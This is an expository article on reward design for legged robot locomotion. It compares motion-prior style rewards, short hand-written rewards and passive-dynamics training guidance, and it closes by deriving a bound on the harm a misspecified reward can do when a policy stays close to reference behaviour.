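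But Vollenweider and colleagues, who devised that shortcut, conclude that a designer spends less time tuning rewards and more time producing motion data, which usually doesn't exist for a specific task. Dividing the clips also requires deciding where one skill ends and another begins, and these decisions are harder to inspect than the clips. The G1 got up, walked and ran with a gate that doesn't match its own description, so a successful demonstration would not have revealed the mistake.

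## How much the style reward counts, and which hand-written terms remain

The choice of clips determines which movements a policy should resemble. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give that resemblance relative to following the command, and which hand-written penalties to keep. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim in *T-GMP* that adding a style reward leaves the policy "significantly less sensitive to reward weighting". If that is true, rough guesses at the weights are good enough, and much of the old tuning work is unnecessary.

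Guo and colleagues use one policy to take the Kuavo, a 1.66-metre humanoid weighing about 55 kilograms, across flat ground, gaps, narrow beams, stairs, slopes and a raised stage. Their reference motion depends on the terrain, whereas Lu and colleagues selected clips by the robot's posture. A generative network takes a height map of the ground ahead and produces reference motion to suit it. The discriminator also receives the height map, so on stairs the policy earns style reward for matching the reference motion for stairs.

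### Fifteen terms, one of them learned

The total reward in *T-GMP* is

w₁ × task + w₂ × regularisation + w₃ × style + w₄ × foothold

| Group | What it scores | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Horizontal velocity; turning rate | 5; 3 |
| Regularisation | Joint velocity, joint acceleration, torque, power, change of action, jerkiness of action, joint limits, sliding feet, hard contacts | 0.00000025 to 1 |
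| Termination | A reset, for example after a fall | 200 |
| Style | The discriminator's output | Not given |
| Foothold | Toes too close to the terrain; soles overhanging an edge | Not given |

The paper lists 12 terms: two for the task, nine penalties and one for termination. The style reward and the two foothold terms bring the total to 15. Guo and colleagues give no values for w₁ to w₄, so readers can't work out how much the style reward counts.

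Apart from the task and style terms, the Kuavo's reward still has 12 hand-written terms, only one fewer than the 13 that the German shepherd recordings replaced. The Kuavo has a harder job than a robot dog on flat ground, so the recordings may still have saved work. But adding a style reward doesn't leave just a task term and a discriminator.

The foothold terms are there because the robot kicked the edges of stairs on the way up and slid on them on the way down. Without these terms, success on descending stairs fell from 93.8% to 85.9%, while success on the other six terrains tested changed by less than three percentage points.

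The training data already included movement on stairs, so the style reward might have prevented this. The height map's low resolution is probably one reason it didn't. Its 9 by 7 points cover 0.8 by 0.6 metres, with neighbouring points about 10 centimetres apart. The edge of a step can lie anywhere between two points, so the discriminator can't reliably distinguish a toe that just clears the edge from one that hits it.

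More hand-set choices went into the data. Guo and colleagues recorded people on each terrain and retargeted the clips with GMR, but some of the results had floating feet or a badly tilted body. The team therefore trained an expert policy for each terrain and used about 30 minutes of the experts' movement as the dataset. For difficult terrains such as stairs and beams, they also constrained the experts' centre of mass and their use of their arms for balance. Under the final policy, the robot lowers its body on stairs and spreads its arms on a beam, and the paper's conclusion presents the arm-spreading as something the robot discovers. At least some of this behaviour probably came from the constraints.

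### When the exploit gait scores higher

This invented example shows how much weight a style reward needs for a natural gait to score higher than an exploit gait. The exploit gait follows its velocity command perfectly but looks nothing like the data. The natural gait misses its commanded velocity by 0.1 m/s and gets a style reward of 0.75, the value for perfect imitation under the formula used to train the robot dog.

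| | Exploit gait | Natural gait |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.905 |
| Style reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with weights of 0.35 (task) and 0.65 (style) | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Total with weights of 0.9 (task) and 0.1 (style) | 0.900 | 0.889 |

With the robot dog's weights, in the third row, the natural gait wins easily. With a split of 0.9 to 0.1, like the one in a 2026 walking study, the exploit wins by a small margin. If w is the task weight and the two weights add up to 1, the totals are equal when

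0.095 × w = 0.75 × (1 − w)

which gives a task weight of about 0.89. Anywhere below that, the designer can change the weights considerably without changing the winner.

The crossover also depends on how steeply the task reward falls with error. For an error of 0.1 m/s, the example's exp(−error) gives 0.905, while *T-GMP*'s exp(−error²) gives 0.990. With the *T-GMP* form, the natural gait loses much less task reward, and the crossover moves to a task weight of about 0.987. A designer can therefore make the exploit score higher than the natural gait by making the task reward steeper, without changing either weight.

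Regularisation terms would change the result again. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the exploit leads by only 0.011, so the natural gait scores higher if the penalties subtract over 0.011 more from the exploit. Vibrating the feet requires rapid changes of action and high joint accelerations, which such terms penalise. But long natural strides may take more torque than a cautious shuffle, in which case a torque penalty pushes the policy toward the shuffle.

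In *RuN* (2025), a system for natural humanoid walking, removing the module that generates reference motion made the robot follow its velocity command better but move much less naturally. Removing the task reward made it imitate the references better but fail at the task.

### A claim without an ablation

Guo and colleagues removed three parts of their method in turn: the generative network, the height map in the discriminator, and the foothold terms. They did not vary the reward weights. Their only support for the claim about sensitivity is a remark that one set of reward parameters needed minimal adjustment for later training runs.

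The arithmetic above supports a limited version of the claim. In the *T-GMP* reward, an error of 0.1 m/s reduces the task reward by about 0.05 after the weight of 5 is applied, while natural movement adds up to 0.75 of style reward. If the penalties affect the natural gait and the exploit equally, w₁ would have to be about 15 times w₃ before an exploit with no style reward received a higher total reward, a mistake few designers would make.

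This margin exists because the exploit looks nothing like the data. Suppose instead that a slightly shuffling gait earns 0.70 for style and a good stride earns 0.75. With a difference of only 0.05, a modest change in the weight on torque or speed can determine which gait the policy learns. A style reward should therefore make training insensitive to these weights when the unwanted gait looks very different from the data, but much less so when that gait is nearly right.

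The baseline results also give some reason to doubt that the reward weights are delicate without a style reward. Guo and colleagues say they designed one reward function for all their policies, and they trained a baseline without a style reward. Its average success over the seven terrains was 89.3%, compared with 90.2% for a standard adversarial motion prior and 97.4% for the full method. The baseline moved stiffly and used its arms badly, but we would expect a lower success rate if the weights were delicate. The hand-written terms seem to have already ruled out the worst gaits.

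A proper test would halve and double each weight, with and without the style reward, and compare how much the gait changes. Adding a style reward to a long list of terms can make training worse. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), the researchers combined a standard adversarial motion prior with all the hand-written terms from their own method. The resulting policies followed commands poorly, stuck too closely to the reference movements or lost any coherent gait. They explain that the discriminator favoured flat-ground motion while the other terms shaped the steps and foot clearance, which left too little freedom for crossing obstacles. The standard prior was a competing method, so they may have tuned it less. *T-GMP* also has data for each terrain, which removes much of the conflict they describe.

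### Which penalties a style reward can replace

The division between the terms that recordings replace and those that stay is clearer in *PhysHSI*, where Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to carry boxes, sit down, lie down and stand up from a chair. They kept seven regularisation terms: two on torque, two on joint velocity, and one each on joint acceleration, joint position limits and changes of action.

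The comparison policies used the same task and regularisation rewards but replaced the style reward with eight hand-written gait terms. These scored the body's height, tilt, vertical speed, and rolling and pitching, the feet's clearance, air time and spacing, and the angle of the hips. A style reward can replace these terms because everything they score is visible in a recording of someone moving.

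The table shows the results in simulation, in scenes like those in the recordings.

| Task | Success, gait terms | Success, style reward | Human-likeness, gait terms | Human-likeness, style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry box | 72.9% | 91.3% | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| Sit down | 83.6% | 96.3% | 1.50 | 4.80 |
| Lie down | 76.7% | 97.9% | 0.50 | 4.80 |
| Stand up | 93.0% | 99.7% | 1.50 | 3.77 |

This is stronger evidence for motion priors than the comparison on the robot dog, because the style reward improved both task performance and the look of the movement across five random seeds. The human-likeness scores need more caution than the success rates. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the paper's sample prompt names each video after the method that produced it.

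The style reward didn't prevent every exploit. Later in training, the G1 took shortcuts with fast, jerky movements. In the box task, the largest rewards come once the box is in place, so a robot that hurries collects them for longer. In response, Wang and colleagues started with a low style weight, which leaves the policy free to explore, and raised it during training. They also added another smoothness term. The designer therefore had to choose a starting weight, a final weight and a schedule instead of a single weight.

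The coefficients in *PhysHSI* are 0.7 for the task, 0.7 for regularisation and 0.3 for style, but the balance between the terms also depends on the size of each reward. The task reward for carrying a box can reach 7.7 per step, while the style reward is 0.69 when the discriminator is undecided. The weighted task reward can therefore be about 26 times the weighted style reward. The task reward for walking in a chosen style reaches only 1.5, so with the same coefficients the ratio would be about five. A designer who copies 0.7 and 0.3 into another project won't necessarily get the same balance.

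### Torque, impact and heat

The torque terms remain in both systems because, as with the robot dog, recordings of poses don't contain forces. Even force plates under the performer's feet would not solve this, because the relevant limits are those of the robot's motors, and the robot's masses differ from the person's.

The gap comes from recording people, not from using a discriminator. The experts in *T-GMP* are simulated robots, so Guo and colleagues could have recorded the robots' torques and given them to the discriminator. They gave it joint angles, joint velocities and the positions of the hands and feet instead. Adding torques would have passed on whatever behavior the experts had learned from their own penalties, so hand-written terms would still have set the limits, but in the earlier stage when the experts were trained.

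Poses don't show impacts, which are also brief. In a clip with 50 frames a second, the frames are 20 milliseconds apart, and much of a foot's collision with the floor can happen between two of them. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Olaf*, when they built a walking robot of the snowman from Disney's films. They used a tracking reward to train the robot to copy a walk that artists had animated, but its heavy footsteps were loud enough to spoil the illusion. The team added a penalty on sudden changes in each foot's vertical speed. They capped the penalty because the physics engine can produce huge changes of speed at contact, which could destabilise training.

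The robot's neck also kept overheating, since small motors inside a costume had to hold up a large head. Müller and colleagues model the motor's temperature T with

rate of change of T = −α × (T − T_ambient) + β × torque²

Under a constant torque, the temperature settles at T_ambient + (β/α) × torque², so doubling the torque quadruples the rise above ambient. The temperature also depends on the past few minutes, so the same nod may be safe when the motor is cold and unsafe when it is hot, a difference that isn't visible in any single frame of animation.

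Their solution gives the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and penalises heating faster than γ × (T_max − T), where γ is a constant, T is the motor's temperature and T_max is the highest temperature allowed. The permitted rate shrinks to zero as the motor approaches its limit. Of the finished reward's 23 terms, 12 concern imitation and survival and 11 concern effort, smoothness, limits and noise. The animation specifies Olaf's character very well but lacks the information needed to protect the motors. *PhysHSI* has no temperature term and lists overheating under heavy boxes as a remaining risk.

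Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* that recordings capture a dog's gait but miss how its body absorbs shocks. They added a reward for leg positions in which the joints can give way on impact, with values from 0 (the leg behaves as if its joints were locked) to 1 (it absorbs the impact completely). The value depends on the robot's masses as well as its pose, so copying a dog's pose doesn't copy its shock absorption. When combined with a style reward from dog clips, the added term lowered the cost of transport from 1.63 to 1.33 on flat ground at 1 m/s, but made almost no difference on rough ground at 2 m/s.

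### A tolerance in place of a weight

If choosing the style weight is difficult, a designer can let the training algorithm adjust it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, pursue style only while the robot remains good at its task. Their rule is

maximise style value, subject to task value ≥ α × best task value

Here a value is the policy's expected total reward over time, and the designer sets α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, the task value may fall at most 10% below its best in exchange for better style.

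Training starts with a warm-up on the task reward alone, and the value reached there becomes the first estimate of the best. If a later policy does better, the estimate rises. The algorithm keeps separate predictions for the task and style rewards, so it can tell how much an action helped with each. It then combines the two using

σ(λ) × task advantage + (1 − σ(λ)) × style advantage

An advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected, and σ maps λ to a weight between 0 and 1. λ rises when task performance drops below the threshold and falls when performance exceeds it. A higher λ gives the task more weight relative to style.

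Wen and colleagues tested this in simulation on a robot arm, the four-legged ANYmal and the GR1 humanoid, using recordings that suited the task badly. ANYmal had to walk sideways after seeing mostly forward trotting, and the GR1 had to cross stairs and stepping stones with data from flat ground. They compared their adaptive method with training on the task alone and with fixed style weights of 0.2 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the GR1 imitated well but failed on both stairs and stepping stones. The adaptive method nearly matched the task-only policies on the task and imitated better than every other policy that could do it. However, the comparison included only two fixed weights, and someone tuning by hand would try more.

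The tolerance α has an advantage over a weight because it always refers to a share of task value, whereas a weight's meaning changes with the size of either reward, as the coefficients in *PhysHSI* showed. But a designer still has to choose α. Wen and colleagues used 0.9 for the arm and the GR1 and 0.7 for ANYmal. They tested its effect only on the arm, where the policy ignored the demonstration at 1.0, kept some of its style at 0.9 and copied it fully at 0.8.

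A share of task value is also less intuitive than it sounds, because the speed error it allows depends on the form of the task reward. If the task reward were only exp(−error²), α = 0.9 would allow a steady error of about 0.32 m/s, but with exp(−error) it would allow only 0.105 m/s. The rule also assumes that the best value is positive. If penalties pushed the best value down to −10, the rule would require 90% of that, or −9, which no policy could reach.

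More importantly, the warm-up uses the task reward alone, which is how the robot dog learned to vibrate its feet. The constraint then favours whatever scores well on that reward, including exploits. Suppose the warm-up finds the exploit gait from the invented example, with a task reward of 1.00. At α = 0.9, the natural gait's 0.905 is still high enough, and it wins on style. At α = 0.95, 0.905 is too low, so the policy has to stay closer to the exploit.

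Wen and colleagues' "task reward" already contains many safeguards against this. It has five hand-written terms for the arm, 12 for ANYmal and 17 for the GR1. The GR1's terms include penalties for sliding feet, a tilted pelvis and having both feet in the air at once. Wen and colleagues also added mirror images of the motion data and the policy's movements, because policies often learned only part of the walking cycle. This sensible fix raised a symmetry score on stairs from 0.741 to 0.811, but it was the designers who required symmetry.

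On a real ANYmal walking at 2 m/s, the policy kept the robot's feet in the air for 0.37 seconds per step, compared with 0.28 for the task-only policy. Average mechanical work fell 14.5%, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules. The standard deviations were 515 and 450 joules, and the robot completed only eight rounds. If those figures describe the variation between rounds, the saving could easily be due to chance.

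A designer can also postpone the choice of weights. In *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a simulated G1 trains with many mixtures of five style terms and receives the current mixture as an input, so a user can choose the mixture after training. The task weight stays at 0.3 and the total style weight at 1.0. The five terms (energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness) are hand-written too, each with hand-set bounds, so users can't ask for a quality that the designers left out.

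### Designing a measure of similarity

Li and colleagues describe these remaining choices in general terms in their survey of learning from demonstrations. They argue that using recordings turns reward design into designing a measure of how similar the robot's movement is to the data. Li and Hutter, two of the survey's three authors, also worked on the constrained method, so the two papers are not independent.

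*T-GMP* gives some support to the argument that motion priors can replace many rewards with one measure of similarity, since it used one discriminator and one set of terms on eight terrains. Without the discriminator, a designer would probably have needed separate terms for arm movement on beams and body height on stairs. But Guo and colleagues added constraints for difficult terrain when they made the data. The final reward could be uniform partly because the dataset already covered the special cases.

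Two experiments now directly support the survey's point that the discriminator's inputs are hand-picked features. When Guo and colleagues removed the height map from the discriminator, success on the beam fell from 96.9% to 81.4%. When the *PhysHSI* team removed the object's position, success at carrying a box fell from 79.3% to 55.4%. Both changes left the reward weights alone. The designers had to know that terrain and boxes affect how a person moves, much as someone writing a penalty has to know which fault to penalise.

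Li and colleagues add that the scale of each input acts as a hidden weight. This follows from the gradient penalty, which squares the discriminator's slope. If a designer gives the foot positions in centimetres instead of metres, every number becomes 100 times larger, so the discriminator needs only a hundredth of the slope to respond to the same movement, and the penalty for that response falls by a factor of 10,000. Dividing each input by its typical variation in the data removes the effect of units, but the weights then depend on how much each input varies across the clips. Neither *T-GMP* nor the constrained method includes a test of input scaling, so the size of this effect on their robots is unknown.

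The survey also warns against crediting an algorithm for natural or efficient movement, because these qualities often come from the data. The G1 in *PhysHSI* picked up a catwalk-like gait from its motion capture clips. When the team left out the smoothing step that removes jitter from the converted clips, the discriminator rewarded the jitter. The human-likeness score for sitting down fell from 4.77 to 1.33, even with all seven regularisation terms in place. To fix this, a designer would have had to find the fault in the data or raise the penalties enough to override it.

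The method matters too. Guo and colleagues trained their policy and the standard adversarial motion prior on the same dataset, so the difference between 97.4% and 90.2% success can't come from the clips alone. Wen and colleagues also compared their adaptive method with fixed weights on the same demonstrations. Both comparisons measure how well the robot does its task while imitating, which the survey describes as a fairer test of an algorithm than efficiency.

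The style reward's efficiency advantage on the A1 robot dog now looks less general. On the A1, it gave a lower cost of transport than the hand-written reward at every speed. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Husky v.2, a four-legged robot with propellers at its knees, with a style reward from 4.5 seconds of dog motion and, separately, with a hand-written reward modelled on the A1's. Before they added the impact term to either reward, the hand-written reward gave the lower cost of transport at all three speeds on both flat and rough ground. At 1 m/s on flat ground, the cost of transport was 1.08 with the hand-written reward and 1.63 with the style reward.

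Only the Husky policy with the hand-written reward received the body's velocity as an input, which may explain part of the gap. The motors and propellers on Husky's legs may also make a dog's gait less suitable for it than for the A1.

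## Walking without recordings: short rewards and passive dynamics

On Husky, a hand-written reward gave a lower cost of transport than dog recordings did, so a designer might leave recordings out altogether. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, did this for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. In simulation, their policies learned to follow velocity commands in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and they then ran on the real robots. This suggests that a short reward can produce a usable walk without recordings.

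### A reward with fewer than ten terms

Seo and colleagues add a term only when training fails without it. Their walking reward contains the following:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Forward and sideways velocity | Follow the command |
| Turning rate | Follow the command |
| Foot height | Guide the swinging foot |
| Distance from a default pose | Avoid extreme joint angles |
| Direction of the feet | Keep the feet parallel |
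| Foot crossing | Keep one foot from crossing the other |
| Staying up | Earn a fixed reward for each step without a fall |
| Torso tilt | Stay upright |
| Change of action | Keep the joint commands smooth |

The reward has nine terms, or slightly more if the torso penalties are counted separately. The team report fewer than ten and say that earlier rewards often had 20 or more. The paper doesn't list the weights, but the code is public.

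The list is shorter than the 13-term baseline for the robot dog. It is also about half as long as the hand-written part of *Booster Lab*'s reward for the T1, even though *Booster Lab* also uses recordings.

Seo and colleagues say that "robust and natural behaviors" can emerge from such simple rewards, and that they are not trying to enforce a particular style. Their walking experiments report only how well the robots follow the commanded velocity. Nobody rated the gaits or measured their energy use. The results show that the reward produces a walk that works on hardware, but not that the walk is natural or efficient.

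At 15 minutes per training run, a designer with one graphics card could try 32 reward settings in an eight-hour day. This weakens the complaint that tuning penalties takes too long, although someone still has to watch each gait and work out what is wrong with it.

### What shapes the gait besides the reward

Much of the specification lies outside those nine terms. The default pose sets both the penalty and the range of each joint command, so it works rather like a one-frame reference motion. Training also uses mirrored copies of the robot's experience, which encourages a symmetrical walk. An episode ends if anything except a foot touches the ground, so the robot can't learn to crawl. One command in five is zero, which teaches the robot to stand instead of stepping on the spot.

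To make exploration easier, the penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer. The simulator varies friction, body mass, motor response and delays, mixes flat and rough ground, and pushes the robot every 5 to 10 seconds.

Seo and colleagues didn't remove these parts one at a time, so their experiment can't show which ones the gait depends on. The robot dog that learned from an energy penalty provides a partial answer, since it needed both the penalty and uneven ground. Fu and colleagues also tracked five common penalties that their reward did not include, on torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and actions. All five fell during training as the robot learned to use less energy, so the energy term achieved much of what the separate penalties are meant to achieve.

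Uneven ground also fixed a fault in a policy trained on human recordings. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoids on about three hours of human locomotion. Their first G1 policy had stiff ankles, which caused no trouble in simulation but made the real robot stumble. The recordings and the penalties on torque and jerky foot motion had not prevented the problem, but roughening the simulated ground solved it.

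For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy without human data. Its reward needed about 14 regularisation terms, compared with five for the policy that used human data. But the human data also required retargeting, a tracking reward with its own weights, and an estimate of the command the performer was following in each frame.

### Effort and pain in place of clips

Researchers had already tried to get a human walk without imitation by using simulated muscles. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained four models of the human body, with 18 to 90 muscles, using

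reward = speed − effort − pain

The speed term reaches its maximum at 1.2 m/s, a comfortable walking pace, and stays there at higher speeds. The effort term includes muscle activity, abrupt changes in muscle signals and the number of active muscles. The pain term includes the torque on a joint forced past its limit and any force on a foot above 1.2 times body weight. Without the pain term, the models could overextend their knees and rest on the joint limits, which kept the legs straight with little muscle activity.

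A strong effort penalty at the start of training made performance collapse, so the team wrote a rule that increases the penalty's weight only while the model walks well and reduces it when performance drops. The rule is similar to the constrained method for ANYmal, but it protects walking speed from the effort penalty instead of from a style reward.

Schumacher and colleagues put no recordings in the reward, but they used measurements of people walking to choose four of its weights. They also used the human data to select the policy they reported, which was the most human-like one saved during ten training runs.

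The 22-muscle model stayed within the normal range of human variation for 73% of the walking cycle, compared with 50% for the 90-muscle model and 43% for the 80-muscle model, although a small constant offset in a joint angle can greatly lower this score. The researchers also tried penalising metabolic energy or cost of transport. These versions sometimes used the muscles less but moved less like people, and the researchers suspect that minimising energy is not enough to produce a human gait. A more efficient gait can therefore be less human-like even in a simulated human body, so we shouldn't expect efficiency and human likeness to coincide in a robot with motors.

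### Training with gravity on a slant

A passive dynamic walker is a legged machine that walks down a gentle slope without motors. Its legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy lost each time a foot hits the ground. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the same effect to help a motorised G1 humanoid learn an energy-efficient gait.

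Their simulated floor stays level, but gravity tilts by 5 degrees in the direction of a forward command. The tilt pushes the robot forwards with a force of

weight × sin(5°) = 0.087 × weight

The tilt supplies this 33-kilogram robot with about 28.5 joules per metre, roughly a quarter of the positive work its motors do at 1 m/s without help. The tilt later shrinks to zero, and about 44% of training takes place under normal gravity.

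Three temporary reward terms fade out with the tilt. One penalises positive motor work, another rewards any speed within a broad band in the commanded direction, and the third penalises having both feet in the air at low speed. Another 14 hand-written terms, including a small energy penalty, stay active throughout. The experiment therefore tests whether training conditions can provide some of what recordings provide, rather than testing a short reward.

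In forward walking without recordings, the full method lowered the cost of transport by 6.8% at 0.5 m/s and 15.2% at 2 m/s, averaged over five training runs. The robot followed its command about as well as before. At 1 m/s, the speed band and work penalty alone lowered the cost of transport by 5.9%, and adding the tilt brought the reduction to 9.7%.

With the speed band, the robot learned to keep stepping about three to four times sooner. The tilt didn't affect how soon it learned this, but it reduced the energy used by the finished gait. Leaving the tilt on permanently doubled the cost of transport at 2 m/s once the robot had to walk under normal gravity.

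The temporary terms again led to unwanted gaits. When Choi and colleagues used the tilt and the work penalty without the speed band, some policies pushed themselves along with one leg and others walked less efficiently. With the full set of commands, the robot hopped on both feet when told to go backwards, so the team added the penalty for having both feet in the air.

### Human clips and tilted gravity, apart and together

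Choi and colleagues then added a style reward based on 127 clips of people walking, about 14 minutes of motion, which they selected from AMASS, a large motion capture collection. They gave the task reward a weight of 0.9 and the style reward 0.1. They trained policies with guidance alone, with the style reward alone, with both and with neither. "Guidance" in the table means the tilt, the temporary terms and a gradual widening of the range of commands.

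The first three columns of results come from forward walking in simulation, averaged over three training runs. "Stuck" is the share of episodes in which the robot made no progress. The last three columns give the cost of transport on a real G1.

| Training | Cost of transport | Velocity error (m/s) | Stuck | Real, forwards | Real, backwards | Real, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% | 0.581 | 0.614 | 0.587 |
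| Guidance | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% | 0.555 | 0.622 | 0.585 |
| Human clips | 0.498 | 0.256 | 15.95% | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.60% | 0.436 | 0.499 | 0.406 |

In simulation, the clips alone cut energy use by 11.7%, and the guidance alone cut it by 3.7%. The 14-term reward already penalised energy, so the further saving from the clips is good evidence for the recordings. The simulated comparison was made at matching speeds, so the saving doesn't come simply from walking more slowly.

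But the clips also more than doubled the velocity error, and the robot got stuck in about one in six forward episodes. Choi and colleagues attribute this partly to slow acceleration and partly to the instability of adversarial training. Adding the guidance reduced stuck episodes to 4.6%, although the rate varied widely between training runs.

The nominal weights may also understate the influence of the clips. The paper multiplies the task reward terms by the 0.02-second time step but doesn't state whether the style reward is scaled the same way. If it isn't, following a command perfectly adds less than 0.04 to the weighted reward per step, while a style reward of 0.75 adds 0.075. Style would then contribute about twice as much as the task despite its weight of 0.1, which could help explain the poor tracking.

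The combined saving was 18.7%, slightly more than expected from the two separate savings, but with only three training runs the difference could be due to chance. The evidence from the real robot is weaker still, because the team tested only one policy per version, with two to six runs for each entry in the table. The guidance made little difference on its own. With the clips, it saved 16% forwards and 17% sideways, but had no effect backwards.

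With the clips, the style reward copied the visible form of a human walk but not the way a person powers it. The robot stood more upright, bent its knees less and swung its arms more naturally. The ankles' share of the positive work done by the main leg joints rose from 5% to 11%, but the hips still did most of the work. In people, the ankles contribute 40 to 50% of positive joint power. Human tendons store and return energy at the ankle, while the G1 has to use motors.

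The energy measurement also leaves out the electricity that motors use to hold a bent knee still, so the straighter knees may save more power than the table shows. Dog clips had the opposite effect on Husky, so designers have to measure the efficiency of a recorded gait on each robot.

### When human likeness stands in for something else

For a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse, walking like a person matters only if it serves another goal, such as saving energy, staying upright or being easy for people to work beside. A designer can measure each of these directly.

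*GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that human motion is "not a robot-native prior", because a robot has different proportions, motor limits and energy use. The low share of work at the G1's ankles supports this argument. However, the same robot walked more efficiently with human clips than without them, so motion from a body unlike the robot's can still improve on the gait a hand-written reward produces.

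Human likeness seems less important for staying upright. Zhang and colleagues compared the *HuMBLE* policy with their policy without human data in simulations of Atlas R1, a Boston Dynamics humanoid, using the same inputs and physical variation. Both withstood pushes about equally well and followed most commands with similar accuracy. The policy without human data usually reached high speeds sooner. The human data helped at very low speeds, probably because the recordings included slow, shuffling steps that are hard to discover from a velocity reward.

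Learning to walk well did not also make the policy look human. The policy without human data lacked the straight knee, heel-to-toe roll and coordinated arm swing of the *HuMBLE* policy. When the team trained a human-like policy further on commands alone, so that the reward no longer favoured human style, its torso began to wiggle and its arms swung unnaturally.

Zhang and colleagues want this style because people may find it easier to anticipate and trust a robot that moves in a familiar way. They cite earlier research for this claim but do not test it with people. Their style metric measures how closely the robot matches the recordings, so it can't show whether people would understand the robot better. Their policy also makes Atlas D1 roll from heel to toe, although its feet are not shaped like a person's, and they do not test whether this motion helps the robot.

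For dance or a film character, resemblance is the goal. A dancer that stays upright but performs the wrong steps has failed, and the recording shows what the steps should have been. Seo and colleagues use no recordings for walking, but they use a tracking reward for a dance that lasts more than two minutes.

On rough ground, copying a regular gait can conflict with the purpose of walking. When Fu and colleagues tested their robot dog on rocks and loose planks, its steps became irregular as it responded to each obstacle. A style reward based on clips from flat ground could penalise those adjustments.

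### Skills with no short reward

Short rewards suit walking unusually well. A simulator can measure velocity exactly, and engineers have spent years finding out which faults to penalise. Seo and colleagues took their foot-height term and penalty schedule from earlier projects, so part of the work behind their nine terms was already done. Their success is little evidence that a short reward would work for a cartwheel, because a target velocity describes almost nothing of that movement.

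Lin and colleagues point out that reward terms which stabilise walking may suppress jogging and running. Their method keeps a trained walking policy fixed, combines its responses at several rhythms and trains a second network to correct the result. It also adds a reward based on a model of a mass bouncing on a spring, which encourages the legs to compress, rebound and leave the ground. This replaces clips of running with a hand-written theory of running, which is possible only for movements that someone understands well enough to describe.

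Seo and colleagues also used recordings to teach the G1 to lift a box, a task whose purpose isn't to look human. The recording provides a way to do the job, so nobody has to write a reward for each part. But each new skill needs suitable clips, and Zhang and colleagues expect climbing and vaulting to require new human recordings.

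## Does staying close to the motion data limit the harm from a wrong reward?

The case for recordings has so far rested on the informal argument that a policy trained to move like the clips can't easily reach the movements where the written reward goes wrong. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a version of this argument. Their theorem bounds the harm a wrong reward can do if the policy stays close to some reference behaviour. None of their experiments involves a walking robot, so we have to check whether motion priors meet the theorem's conditions.

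Laidlaw and colleagues assume that a designer writes a reward with some ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so average speed seems a reasonable reward for traffic control. In simulation, a policy trained on this reward stopped a car on a motorway on-ramp indefinitely. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the problem with the reward did not show up in their behaviour. The vibrating robot dog is similar, because a real dog whose trunk moves at the right speed is normally walking or running.

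### Deriving the bound

Let R be the true reward, which scores what the designer wants, and let P be the written reward. Nobody can write R down, but the proof only assumes that it exists. For any state, let d be the share of time the reference behaviour spends there, and let q be the policy's share.

Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference. Let r be their correlation there, and assume it is positive. P then splits into two parts:

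P = r × R + √(1 − r²) × Z

Z is the part of the written reward that has nothing to do with the designer's intention. Over the reference, it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with R. Since all three quantities average 0 over the reference, the policy's averages are also its gains over the reference:

gain in P = r × gain in R + √(1 − r²) × gain in Z

The danger lies in the last term, because a policy can raise P by raising Z while R stays the same or falls. The rest of the proof limits how far Z can rise. The gain in Z is the sum over states of (q − d) × Z, which we can rewrite as the sum of

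[√d × Z] × [(q − d) / √d]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the square root of the sum of the first factors squared, times the same for the second factors. The first root is the standard deviation of Z over the reference, which is 1. The second is √χ², where

χ² = sum over states of (q − d)² / d

So the gain in Z is at most √χ², and rearranging gives the bound:

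gain in R ≥ [gain in P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

χ² is 0 when the policy spends its time exactly as the reference does, and it grows as the two diverge. If a policy uses only a fraction f of the reference behaviour, in the original proportions, χ² is 1/f − 1. Using only a fifth of the reference gives 4, and using only a tenth gives 9.

### Sound strides and limps with the same score

Suppose r is 0.5 and the policy gains 2 standard deviations in P. At χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.73) / 0.5, or 0.54, so the policy must be better than the reference. At χ² = 9, the lower bound falls to (2 − 2.60) / 0.5, or −1.20, so the policy could be considerably worse than the reference.

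An invented set of recordings shows how the same written score can go with either result.

| Movement in the recordings | Share of time | Written reward P | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow | 80% | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Right speed, sound stride | 10% | 2 | 2.94 |
| Right speed, limping | 10% | 2 | −0.94 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.5 over these recordings. Three policies that always move at the right speed each gain exactly 2 in P, but their true rewards differ. The policy that limps half the time, as in the recordings, has a χ² of 4 and a true gain of 1.00. The policy that always limps has a χ² of 9 and a true loss of 0.94. The policy that never limps also has a χ² of 9, but its true gain is 2.94.

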